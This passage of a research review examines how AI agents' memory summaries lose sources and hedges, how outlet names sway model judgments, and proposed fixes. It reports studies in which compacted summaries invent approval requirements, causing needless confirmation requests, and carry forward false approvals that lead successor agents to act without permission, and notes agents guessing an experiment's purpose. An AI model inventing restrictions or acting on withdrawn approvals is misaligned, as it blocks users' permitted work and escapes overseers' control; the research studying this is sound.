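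The agents may also have guessed what the experiment was about, and the researchers saw clear signs of this in some of the output. In the *PIMMUR* audit, leading models correctly identified the purpose of a social simulation in 65 percent of cases. This experiment's purpose was fairly easy to guess, because the survey about unions came straight after a series of unexplained rejections. The researchers also asked the agents to write the notes, so the study doesn't show that agents would record such experiences unprompted.

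### Rules that the agent invents

Chu studied a related problem in compaction itself, where summaries contain permissions or requirements that nobody gave. The agents did simulated office work, such as correcting customer records or publishing a report. Each task listed which actions the agent could take freely, which needed approval and which were forbidden. After compaction, a successor agent continued with only the system prompt and the summary.

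Two AI readers checked the summaries that a rule-based program had flagged. On new tasks, they confirmed invented restrictions in 1.2 percent of the summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4 percent of those by gpt-oss-20b. They confirmed false approvals in 0.1 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because nobody read the unflagged summaries and human readers confirmed more errors than the AI readers did. The risk also grows with repetition, since at 2.4 percent per summary, a task with ten independent compactions would have a 22 percent chance of at least one invented restriction.

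In many of these errors, the summary kept a permission but left out the fact that made it invalid. Chu traced 42 false approvals and found that 18 followed a real approval that someone had later withdrawn. Another 21 followed a remark, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval", by a person with no authority to approve anything.

Invented restrictions often began as the agent's own doubts. In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent's earlier reasoning had linked the action with approval, often as a guess like "Before publishing, I might need approval". The summary then turned the guess into a requirement. A research agent could similarly turn a tentative thought about rent control into a firm claim, which would have no outside source to check.

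To test whether the invented sentences changed what the successor did, Chu restored each task to the moment of compaction and ran it again with those sentences replaced by neutral filler. In other runs, the successor received the full history. The table shows how often the successor asked for confirmation when the summary contained an invented restriction, and how often it acted without permission when the summary contained a false approval.

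| Error in the summary | Original summary | Sentence replaced | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented restriction, main test | 85% | 80% | 34% |
| Invented restriction, follow-up | 78% | 68% | 35% |
| False approval, two sets combined | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| False approval, later set | 35% | 23% | 8% |

Replacing the false approvals seems to have prevented many unauthorized actions. However, Chu decided to combine the first two sets after seeing the results, and the drop in the later set was not statistically significant. For restrictions, the main test found no significant effect (p = 0.58). The follow-up found a significant effect (p = 0.027), but the result depended heavily on a few tasks.

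Giving the successor the full history helped much more than deleting the bad sentence. Often the agent had asked to publish to the wrong place, been refused, and then written that publishing needed approval. Deleting that sentence still left the successor without the name of the right place. Stating the correct permission, including the place, stopped most of the requests. Similarly, deleting "rent caps reduce supply" from a research agent's summary would remove a bad conclusion but would not restore the permit figures or the landlords' name.

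Chu's main models were small, and the successors never saw the user's original request, which probably made them rely more on the summary than a commercial agent would. But Chu also cites an OpenAI report of a case during training in which a successor followed task restrictions its predecessor had invented.

Changing one sentence in the system prompt prevented most of the invented restrictions. Chu replaced "Some actions need approval" with a statement that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. The share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 5.0 to 1.8 percent on the development tasks and from 1.8 to 0.3 percent on new ones, while the agents sought required approvals about as often as before. A research agent told vaguely that some sources are biased might likewise invent doubts about particular sources and pass them on as fact, though Chu did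 not test this.

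## How much a source's name changes what a model concludes

By the time an agent answers, the claim that Eastmere's rent cap led to the loss of 4,000 homes may no longer be attributed to Build Eastmere. The case for keeping the name is that readers can then discount a claim from an interested party. *Under the Influence* notes that people find scientific research less credible once they learn it was privately funded. In the earlier worked example, losing the source raised the probability a reader gave the landlords' claim from 0.56 to 0.80.

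The argument for dropping a source's name is that models pick up biases about well-known sources in training, and those biases can sway a judgment whatever the text says. A model biased against right-leaning newspapers might ignore a sound permit figure because one of them printed it. The arguments for keeping and dropping the name both depend on how the model uses it, so researchers can test them by changing the name and leaving the text alone.

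### Choosing an article

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models on coverage of 3,855 news events from AllSides. For each event, a model had to choose one of three articles, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and explain why. The researchers ran the test with outlet names shown, with names hidden, and with names shown plus an instruction not to favour any source. In three more versions, they swapped names between the articles, for example exchanging the left-leaning and right-leaning outlets' names.

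Most of the larger models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, and much of this preference depended on the outlet's name. Models picked right-leaning articles more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to be biased did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

In a more controlled test, the models were shown two stories with the same meaning under different outlet names and chose the one they judged to have higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would show no preference between outlets. Larger models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Phi-4 had strong preferences and largely agreed on how the outlets ranked, while the smallest Llama and Qwen models had weak preferences.

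These results show that names matter, but not that the models were wrong to use them, since an outlet's record of accuracy is evidence about its next story. Swapping names can't separate trust based on accuracy from trust based on politics, because the outlets may differ in both. A model can also choose an article without believing it.

### Citing one side more than the other

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found a similar effect in citations. They collected 1,340 pairs of passages from 2024, each pair covering one event from a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet. The passages averaged 89 words, about the length of a generous search excerpt. A model answered a question using both passages and cited what it used. With L citations to the left-leaning passages and R to the right-leaning ones, the citation preference index is

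100 × (L − R)/(L + R)

Five models scored between 5.0 and 10.6, with GPT-4o at 9.2. A score of 10 means 55 citations to left-leaning sources for every 45 to right-leaning ones. All five models leaned left, but moderately.

Removing the outlet names cut the index substantially and left a slight lean to the left. Swapping the names moved the index by about the same amount again, nearly reversing the original preference. This pattern fits a simple sum in which the text contributes t and the names contribute n. The index is then t + n with the real names, t with no names and t − n with swapped names, and n is much larger than t. Traditional search systems, given the same passages, stayed between about −3 and 3 in every version.

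Dai and colleagues also asked the models which side each passage came from. GPT-4o was right 64 percent of the time from the text alone, where guessing would give 50 percent, and 99.8 percent of the time from the outlet's name alone. This comparison overstates the advantage of knowing the name, because the correct answer was itself based on AllSides' rating of the outlet. A balanced article in a right-leaning newspaper counted as right-leaning, and no reader could have worked that out from the text. Still, if compression removes the outlet's name, even a fairly capable model often can't tell which side a passage came from, so it has little basis for discounting what the passage says.

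### Outlet names and how a model reads the text

A source's name can also change how a model classifies an article's political leaning. In *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, Park and Kim (2025) had models label 4,500 articles as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, first with no outlet named and then with each of nine outlet names attached. All six main models shifted their labels towards the outlets' reputations.

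Invented outlets had a similar effect. The researchers made up names by combining parts of real ones, as in "Millennial Times". On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), left-sounding names moved Qwen2.5-72B's labels by an average of −0.28 and right-sounding names by +0.45. These outlets have no history, so the model must have been responding to how the names sound.

In a dataset that labels articles individually, source names had more influence on a model's conclusions about articles that weren't strongly partisan. A summary that removes a loaded word like "chokehold" but keeps the newspaper's name may therefore give the name more influence than it had beside the original text.

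The name can affect the summary too. When Park and Kim attached an outlet's name to an article, the share of people and organizations described negatively in Mistral Small's summary rose or fell by an average of 16 percentage points. Part of this change may be random, since two summaries of the same article would differ somewhat anyway. If the rest is real, an outlet's name can influence a summary that doesn't mention it, and hiding the name from the agent that reads the summary wouldn't remove that influence.

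Park and Kim tried to weaken the effect of outlet names by having GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite the labelling prompt. They scored each prompt on a measure that combines how far names shift the labels with how consistently the shifts match the outlets' reputations. For Qwen2.5-72B, the combined score fell from 0.53 to 0.28, which they interpret as the model becoming nearly insensitive to names. But while consistency fell from 0.61 to 0.09, the size of the shifts fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, so names still changed the labels almost as much, though in less predictable directions. The same prompt worked better on Gemma 2 27B, where the size of the shifts fell from 0.48 to 0.18.

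### Judging the speaker instead of the statement

The largest reactions to a label come from a study that named no outlets, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), which later appeared in *Science Advances* under a slightly different title. Germani and Spitale had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, including no stated author, "a person", "a person from China" and another language model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

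When no author was named, average agreement was nearly always above 90 percent, whichever model had written the text. Attributing the text to a person from China lowered agreement for all four models, most of all for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. On international relations, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24 percentage points and Grok 2's by 14. The drops for Mistral and o3-mini were under 5 points, and Mistral's was not statistically significant.

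Some ratings fell to zero when the named source was given a nationality. DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty 85 percent when it was attributed to "a person" and zero when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95 percent from "a person" and zero from "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale think the models were checking whether a statement matched the view expected of its speaker.

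On a factual question, this habit would often point the wrong way. In the earlier example, Build Eastmere says that the cap reduced housebuilding with probability 0.9 if it did and 0.7 if it didn't. Suppose that otherwise the group says the cap did no harm. It would then say so with probability 0.1 if the cap did reduce housebuilding and 0.3 if it didn't, a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of no harm. That takes even odds to a probability of 0.75, whereas the group's usual claim takes them only to 0.56 in the other direction. An unexpected admission deserves more weight than a predictable complaint, and a model that marks it down for being out of character gets this backwards. (Agreeing with a political principle is not the same as believing a fact, so the experiment doesn't show that models would make this particular mistake.)

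### Knowing which source is better and acting on it

Reputation complicates all of these experiments. To test whether models make good use of information about a source, Zhang and colleagues invented sources and stated their track records. In each scenario, two sources disagreed about a fact. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight, which is no better than chance. The researchers then swapped the two records, kept everything else the same, and measured how much the model's choices changed. In separate prompts, they asked the model which source had the better record.

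They also varied whether reports came from separate original records or a single shared one. In one test, they varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence at the same time. In another, two speakers each passed on a report, and only the origin of the reports changed. The table shows results from the 300 main scenarios. The first column of figures gives the percentage of correct answers, and the others give changes in the model's choices, in percentage points.

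| Model | Identifies the better source | Effect of swapping track records | Effect of separate origins, other factors varying | Effect of separate origins alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 0.7 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 20.0 |

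All six models almost always identified the better source, but only GPT-6 Sol sided with it every time, as a reader who has to choose should when the other source is no better than a coin toss. Swapping the sources' records made no difference to Qwen3.8-27B's choices and very little to GPT-5.4's. Qwen3.5-27B's choices depended far more on the order of the reports, which changed them by 44 points.

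A model that can recognize a shared origin may allow for it in one situation and ignore it in another. GPT-6 Sol correctly identified where reports came from every time, but in the test where several factors varied, a shared origin had almost no effect on its choices. This is probably because track records had an effect of 94 points in that test, which left little room for anything else. When only the origin varied, its effect was 42 points. Repetition alone changed Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 17 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 23 points in the opposite direction.

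Schuster (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models with invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference. An agent with one note attributed to a university and three attributed to a campaign group might therefore favor the campaign group's claim.

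Some models make better use of track records with help. When Zhang and colleagues restated the facts about each source in plain prose, the effect of swapping records rose from 1 to 26 points for Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 for Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts in a structured ledger made no clear further difference, but a ledger with a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points for both models. Track records did not affect a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, under any of these conditions. This suggests that a labelled source field in an agent's notes may have little effect unless the agent also has instructions for using it.

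A vaguer request seems to help less. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model assessed how trustworthy its retrieved documents were and then rewrote its answers to questions about common misconceptions. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Which models are worse off without the source

Losing an attribution hurts only a model that would have used it. On this evidence, the loss would hurt GPT-6 Sol most and Qwen3.8-27B not at all. Most of the models in Kwon's access tests were closer to Qwen, since a note's phrasing affected them far more than its source did.

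A model that ignores track records may still react to famous names. The Qwen2.5 models did so in both the citation and the labelling experiments. Those are older models doing different tasks, so the results may not hold for Qwen3.8. But a model that ignores track records and reacts to famous names would be better off without outlet names, because it would lose that prejudice and wouldn't have used the names to discount unreliable sources anyway.

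Khan, Dai and Park all found that outlet names tended to affect larger models more, with a few exceptions. They tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so it isn't clear how strongly a real newspaper's name would affect GPT-6 Sol or its rivals.

For a model that both discounts and prejudges sources, hiding names reduces one error but introduces another. Suppose the careful source from the earlier example, whose report should raise a claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.95, is a right-leaning newspaper. A model prejudiced against such newspapers gives the report no weight and stays at 0.5. With the name hidden, the model reaches 0.80, which is much closer to 0.95. But it also gives 0.80 to the landlords' claim, which should get 0.56.

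Dai and colleagues reject hiding names for a related reason. Names help a model distinguish reputable journalism from unverified material, and without them it might cite more misinformation. This is plausible, but their experiment measured the political balance of citations, not their accuracy, so it doesn't show how much more misinformation a model would cite.

### Replacing the name with a description

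One compromise is to replace the source's name with a description of what a reader needs to know about it. A note could attribute the figure of 4,000 homes to "a landlords' campaign group whose last two estimates proved too high" (a track record invented for this example). This keeps the reasons for caution without the reputation attached to the name. The description may also be more informative, since "Build Eastmere" sounds like a civic improvement project.

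Khan and colleagues replaced sources' names with credentials, such as an outlet's age or its number of followers. The models used these inconsistently. Some preferred sources with more followers and others preferred sources with fewer, and the models attached different levels of prestige to two ways of stating age, "K years old" and "established in year Y". They were more consistent with the h5-index, a citation measure for academic journals and conferences, and all of them favoured higher scores. But age and follower counts are weak evidence of accuracy, so there is no obvious right way to use them.

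The benchmark from Zhang and colleagues is a closer test, because its sources have no reputation and their track records do bear on accuracy. Describing a source's track record would work well for GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.3, but would barely help with GPT-5.4 or the Qwen models without extra instructions. Neither study described a source's interest in the claim, so neither shows whether describing a source as "a landlords' campaign group" would lead a model to discount its estimate by the right amount.

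*Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024) proposed describing news outlets with media background checks, which are short profiles of an outlet's ownership, funding, political leaning and failed fact-checks. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) compared model-written checks of 200 outlets with ones written by volunteers at the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Without outside documents, the checks written by eight models matched only 24 to 29 percent of the facts in the volunteers' versions and contradicted 5 to 11 percent. Giving the models access to a collection of about 22,000 web documents raised the share of matching facts by at most 3 percentage points.

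A small campaign group would probably be harder to profile than a news outlet, because less has been written about it. A description of the source can also bring back the slant that the summary removed. "A landlords' campaign group" and "a group campaigning for more housing" could both accurately describe Build Eastmere, but a reader would probably trust the estimate less after reading the first description.

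## Designs that keep attribution while removing slant

A good note on the Eastmere article would drop "chokehold", keep "may have" and a description of Build Eastmere, and mention that a university study suggests the opposite. No single remedy does all of this. Some change the format of notes or the structure of the memory store, some check a summary before the agent relies on it, and others rewrite slanted text or combine sources from opposing sides. Researchers have mostly tested the memory remedies on office work, programming and personal conversations, so their value against political slant is partly inferred.

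### Notes with labelled fields

A model that shortens notes tends to delete whatever looks like phrasing and keep whatever looks like content. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon tested whether a claim's source and doubt survive better when they look like content. In brackets, they look like an aside:

> The rent cap cost Eastmere 4,000 new homes (per an estimate by Build Eastmere, a landlords' campaign group; hedged)

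The labelled version gives the source and the certainty a line each, under the headings SOURCE and CERTAINTY.

Kwon wrote 60 claims on subjects including medicine, scheduling and the news, each in one version with labels and one with brackets. A model had to shorten a batch of eight notes, including the test claim, to 25 words in one condition and 12 in another. A second call to the same model, given only the result, judged whether the claim was stated as fact, stated with some qualification, or missing. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the qualification in 30.3 percent of cases with labels and 14.4 percent with brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1 and 40.8 percent.

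Haiku's results at 25 words show what happened to the rest:

| Outcome | Labelled fields | Brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Claim kept with its qualification | 44% | 21% |
| Claim kept as a bare fact | 11% | 28% |
| Claim dropped | 45% | 52% |

Among the claims that survived, a fifth lost their attribution and read as fact in the labelled format, compared with more than half in the bracketed format. Labels therefore reduced the number of lost attributions as well as the number of lost claims.

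Labels had shown little or no benefit on an earlier set of ten claims, so Kwon wrote 60 new ones and published a prediction before testing them on Haiku. The gain was 15.6 points, almost the same as before. Labels did better on 38 of the new claims and worse on one.

Kwon also changed the format one feature at a time. Adding labels to text that was already on separate lines raised retention by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Padding a bracketed note until it was the longest version helped neither model. Stating the source and certainty in full sentences instead of short phrases added 12.5 points on Haiku and almost nothing on Sonnet.

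Notes in full sentences did about as well overall as notes with labelled fields, but a simple program can check the labelled fields. It can check that the certainty field isn't "asserted" when the article hedges, and that the source field isn't empty when the article names a speaker. The program still has to find the hedges and speakers in the article, and word lists miss many of them. It also can't tell whether the source field names the right speaker.

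The format requires one change to a prompt and no extra model calls, but it is far from a complete fix. Haiku still dropped the qualification about 70 percent of the time under these tight limits, and the benefit was small under looser ones. The test also counted any remaining sign of doubt as a success, so a memory that kept "may have" would pass even if it no longer mentioned the landlords.

The gain was weakest for claims whose sources disagreed. On seven such claims it was about 12 points for Haiku and roughly zero for Sonnet. Political claims are usually of this kind, and with one source field per note, the disagreement has to fit on one line:

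> CLAIM: the rent cap cost Eastmere 4,000 new homes
> SOURCE: Build Eastmere estimates 4,000, but a university study found permits fell as steeply in towns with no cap
> CERTAINTY: contested

Kwon suggests allowing more than one attribution, but has not tested it. Another option is a separate record for each side. The earlier labelled note on the landlords' estimate would stay as it is, and the university study would get its own:

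> CLAIM: permits fell as steeply in neighbouring towns with no rent cap
> SOURCE: local university study
> CERTAINTY: asserted
> AS_OF: one month before the landlords' estimate appeared in the press

A later compaction might keep only one of the two records, leaving the agent with a well-attributed note from one side and no sign that another side exists. If Haiku dropped each record independently at the 45 percent rate in the table, both would survive 30 percent of the time and exactly one would survive about half the time.

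### Keeping evidence apart from claims

A developer can also change what the memory store contains, rather than how a note reads. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a store called MEMIR, which keeps word-for-word passages, search cues such as names and dates, and claims as separate types of record. Only claims count as facts, and every claim must point to at least one passage. A search may match a passage or a cue, but the agent receives the result only through a linked claim. An agent asking about Eastmere would get the claim about 4,000 homes together with the sentence that names Build Eastmere.

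MEMIR averaged 48.3 out of 100 on BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about very long conversations, compared with 40.7 for the next best system and 37.1 for Mem0. On questions about resolving contradictions, it scored 32.3, a clear gain over the next best system's low score of 20.6. These contradictions came from conversations, not rival news reports. On another benchmark, MEMIR did worse than its best rivals at questions that combine several pieces of information. It also needs extra model calls to extract the records and choose among them.

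For a slanted article, the design can bring "chokehold" back along with the attribution, as any verbatim storage can. It also discards search results that have no linked claim. If the model never turned the long article's caveat about interest rates into a claim, the agent wouldn't see the caveat, even though the store still contains it.

*REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the written summary unchanged and adds up to 4,096 vectors, called soft tokens, which the model reads after the summary. A separate network produces these vectors from the agent's history. Training adjusts this network until the model, given the summary and the vectors, responds as it would with the full history.

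The test used 92 questions about large document collections. Coverage is the share of expected points an answer included, and the citation score measures how accurately the answer cited documents for those points.

| What the model received | Coverage | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Full documents | 72.5 | 56.6 |
| Summary | 67.6 | 57.0 |
| Summary plus more text | 67.5 | 56.9 |
| Summary plus soft tokens | 68.0 | 61.0 |

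The soft tokens improved citations by four points, while the same amount of additional text had no effect. This agrees with Kwon's finding that length alone doesn't help. Citations were about as accurate with the ordinary summary as with the full documents. Summaries can evidently keep attribution, at least when the question requires it.

REMORY requires access to the model's internals, and people can't read its vectors. Its training goal is a deeper problem for political use, because a network that perfectly reproduced the model's response to the full history would also reproduce the effect of every loaded word in it. That network's retained share would be 1, compared with 0.35 for the ideal summary in the earlier worked example.

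### Checking a summary before the agent relies on it

Software can also inspect a summary before it replaces the agent's history. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, report that 21 of 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems called for decisions or next steps as well as a record. The summarizing model therefore adds its own reasoning, which the agent can't later distinguish from what it observed.

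In summaries from OpenClaw, a widely used program, about 3 percent of exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, and 68 percent of open to-do items had no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. These figures are upper bounds, because the judge tended to label too many entries as unsupported. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs and found that in 29 of them, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. In one task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". In the summary, this became a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line instead of marking it "no".

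Their remedy, source-judged compaction, splits each summary into entries and retrieves passages from the history that might support them. A small judge model estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those passages or from the previous summary. The software deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts.

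| Benchmark and model | Full history | Ordinary summary | Pruned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

Pruning with a separate judge helped in every case, and the judge cost less than $2 per 1,000 tasks. But when the summarizing model judged its own entries, the results were worse than with no pruning in three of the four cases.

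For a research agent, this check would probably catch a conclusion the agent had invented, such as "so rent caps reduce supply", but it would do much less about claims from the article. "Eastmere's rent cap cost the city 4,000 new homes" would probably pass even though it has lost its source and its "may have", because the information came from a web page. The previous summary also counts as a source, so an entry that passes once can support itself in the next round. Min and Chen acknowledge that the method filters by origin, not truth. Supported entries were correct 92.2 percent of the time and unsupported ones 90.6 percent.

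Slipstream, a system from Chen and colleagues, tests whether a summary is good enough for the work that follows. While one model writes the summary, the agent continues for a few steps with its full history. A judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps used and supports the same plan. If not, Slipstream repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

Slipstream raised success rates by 1.3 to 8.8 points over ordinary compaction. It also cut running time by 11 to 40 percent, because the agent no longer waits for the summary. Tests in which summaries were accepted without being checked showed that the accuracy gain came from the judge. The method suits the most common problem, omission, which caused about 90 percent of the failures that the researchers traced to compaction.

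But the judge sees only two to four steps on average. That was enough to catch most errors in programming and web search, where a missing fact soon leads to a wrong action. A missing attribution, however, may not matter until the agent writes its final answer, perhaps dozens of steps later. Like REMORY, Slipstream measures summaries against the agent's behavior with the full history. If the article's rhetoric has already swayed the agent, the judge will pass a summary that preserves the resulting plan.

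*Memory Is a Derivation* gives reasons to be cautious about relying on a model to verify memories. It examined 400 memories that models had written from long conversations. The passages cited for a memory often failed to support it, but searching more of the earlier conversation found support in about 60 percent of those cases. A check limited to the cited passages would therefore reject many good memories.

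Verification was much worse at stopping unsupported memories. *Memory Is a Derivation* tested three verifying models on 313 supported memories and 78 unsupported ones. Even with more history and instructions to check every relation in a memory, the models accepted 59 to 89 percent of the unsupported memories. Plausible background was part of the problem. In controlled cases, models accepted 65 to 88 percent of invalid memories when the history contained plausible but insufficient facts, and at most 10 percent when irrelevant passages replaced those facts. A memory that Eastmere's permits fell because of the cap would have the same kind of plausible background.

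Stricter checking can cause a verifier to reject valid memories. In the study, adding four true details to the list of things to verify cut Gemma's acceptance of valid memories from 93 to 3 percent and Llama's from 97 to 36 percent, but hardly changed Qwen's. A verifier that requires a confirmed source, date, scope and degree of certainty for every political claim might reject nearly everything. That would lead to errors too, because in the same study, removing a memory that a question depended on caused about as many wrong answers as distorting it.

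### Rewriting in neutral language

None of the remedies so far is designed to remove loaded wording. The obvious way is to have a model rewrite the text neutrally, and some results look excellent. *AutoJourn* (2026), a system for producing and editing news, rewrites biased sentences with small models trained on Wikipedia edits and falls back on a larger model when needed. After rewriting, an automatic detector's estimate of the probability that a sentence was biased fell by 82 to 91.5 percent.

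*Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) reports a stricter test with a very different result. Liu had a model slant 60 news articles for or against someone in the story without changing the facts. Some versions used loaded words, some changed a sentence's grammatical subject, and others moved information up or down in the article. Liu had a record of every edit, so it was possible to count how many a neutral rewrite undid.

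The three models tested, from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, preserved most of the facts (about 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1) but undid only 4 to 7 percent of the edits. Even when a model correctly identified the type and direction of the slant, it undid only 7 percent. Changes to the order of information were the hardest to reverse. The models undid 1 to 4 percent of these, compared with 4 to 8 percent of edits that used loaded words.

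The two results partly measure different things. A detector that scores one sentence at a time misses the slant in an article that leads with the landlords' estimate and gives its weaknesses little prominence. Liu's figures may understate the improvement, because a rewrite could make a sentence milder without undoing the exact edit. Together, the results suggest that models can tone down individual sentences but leave most of an article's structure in place.

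Rewriters may also "correct" articles that don't need it. Kimi, the best of the three at recognizing slant, reported slant in 75 percent of the articles that Liu had left unaltered. If a rewriter treats one side's vocabulary as normal and the other's as loaded, it will edit only the second side's articles. The summary would then carry the summarizer's slant instead of the source's, and readers would have less reason to suspect it.

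Experiments with people show that a neutral tone isn't enough. *Can AI Debias the News?* reports an experiment in which a model replaced emotive words in opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American outlet. The 179 Republicans in the study trusted the new headlines no more than the originals. In a second experiment, the model changed how the headlines framed the issue, and conservatives found them more trustworthy and more complete.

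Greater trust in a rewritten article is a success if the aim is to get people to consider the other side's news. For an agent, it is an improvement only if the text deserves that trust. A rewritten article from a landlords' group could be more persuasive because it no longer sounds like the group wrote it, even if its claims are just as slanted.

### Summaries of opposing sources

Rewriting one article can't add a university study that the article left out, but a summary of several articles might include the study if one of them mentions it. *NeuS* introduced the task of writing a neutral summary from several articles in 2022, using groups of three American news reports on the same event, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Experts had written a neutral summary of each group for the system to imitate. The paper warns that "center" doesn't mean free of bias, because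 centrist editors also choose what to report.

In *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, Lei and Huang (2025) gave the summarizer a graph of the events in the three articles. Their software extracts each article's events, links those that cause or contain one another, and marks moral judgments such as "fairness" or "harm". It also matches events across articles to show which ones all three report and which appear in only one.

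With this map, GPT-4's score on a measure of political polarization fell from 75.9 to 31.8 (lower is better). Simpler methods may achieve much of that reduction. Showing GPT-3.5 a single example cut its score from 77.3 to 44.3, while the map cut it to 32.4. Llama 2, an older open model, scored 30.3 after training on the expert summaries and 27.9 when the map was added.

Matching events across articles can also cause a summarizer to lose strong evidence. If only one outlet reports the university study, the map marks the study as that outlet's choice, just as it would mark a partisan aside. A summarizer that keeps mainly what all sides report would then drop the study, even though it is the strongest evidence on the question.

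A summary can also sound neutral while using only some of its sources. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025) gives an example in which the summarizer NeutraSum covered the cancellation of part of President Biden's agenda. The model took its objective-sounding sentences from the centrist and right-leaning articles and none from the left-leaning one. One example doesn't establish a pattern, but it shows that choosing sentences for their tone can leave out one side's coverage.

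Prompts for fairness need fewer resources than maps or training but are less dependable. Huang and colleagues tried four in their tests of 13 open models. One asked the model to act as a fair summarizer, and another listed each publisher's political leaning. The effects varied from model to model. None of the prompts reliably made summaries match the sources' attitudes towards the people and organizations involved, and neither did having the largest model in a family pick the fairest summary.

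More specific instructions may work better. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, asked models to count how many texts took each side before summarizing them. Each input was either eight product reviews or 30 political tweets, split evenly or three to one. Counting made the summaries more proportionate in many cases, especially when the prompt also told a larger model to reason step by step. The gains were mixed, and the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, did not benefit consistently. In one example it skipped the count. Supplying the true counts worked best, but developers rarely have them.

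Counts of each side are also the right guide only for summarizing opinions, such as what people think about rent control. They can be badly misleading about whether a rent cap reduced housebuilding, because three articles repeating Build Eastmere's estimate still provide only one estimate.

Equal space causes a similar problem, known as false balance. Suppose the university study concludes that the cap made no difference, and is as reliable as the careful source in the earlier example, which was right 95 percent of the time. The landlords' claim multiplies the odds that the cap reduced housebuilding by 9/7, and the study divides them by 19. A reader who starts from even odds should end at a probability of about 0.06, but one who gives both sides equal weight stays at 0.5. The summary could quote each side accurately, in neutral language, and still leave the reader far from what the evidence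 supports. Model-written summaries showed the same pull towards the middle in earlier tests, which would make this mistake harder to notice.

A summary of opposing sources needs to include who supports each claim and on what evidence. Otherwise, even if the summary corrects a slanted selection of facts, its readers can't judge how much weight to give each one.

### Going back to the original

The simplest alternative is for the agent to store a link to the source with each note and reread the source before an important judgment. This recovers any hedges, attributions and caveats that compression dropped, and no verifier has to guess which of them matter. But it also brings back the loaded wording, and it can't recover what the author left out.

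| Remedy | Selection of facts | Loaded wording | Attribution and doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | No | Only if the claim field uses plain words | Often keeps them |
| MEMIR | No | Can bring it back | Links claims to passages |
| REMORY | Recovers little | No | Improves citations |
| Source-judged compaction | No | No | Removes the agent's own unsupported claims |
| Slipstream | Restores what the next steps need | No | Only if the next steps use them |
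| Neutral rewriting | No | Softens words, rarely changes order | No |
| Opposing sources | Yes, if the sources differ | Partly | Only if the summary names them |
| Counting opinions | Corrects proportions | No | No |
| Rereading the original | Restores what compression cut | Brings it back | Restores them |

The closest evidence on rereading comes from comparisons with agents that kept their full history. In Min and Chen's tests, agents with the full history beat those with pruned summaries in three of four cases, by 2 to 11 points. The agents with pruned summaries used 12 to 46 percent fewer tokens in three of the four. In the tests by Xia and colleagues, the full documents gave the best coverage but no better citations than the summary. Neither comparison involved partisan text, and the experiments by Geng and colleagues suggest that reading a slanted source in full can shift an agent's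 views substantially.

Selective rereading could avoid much of this overhead. To restore the attribution, an agent needs only the sentence of the Eastmere article that contains the estimate, which in this case has no loaded words. Xia and colleagues describe a programming task in which the summary recorded an error and the name of a backup file but not the exact edits. Because the summary mentioned the error, the agent knew what to look for, reread both files and fixed the problem. An agent reading the note "Eastmere's rent cap cost the city 4,000 new homes" would have no similar cue to reread the article.

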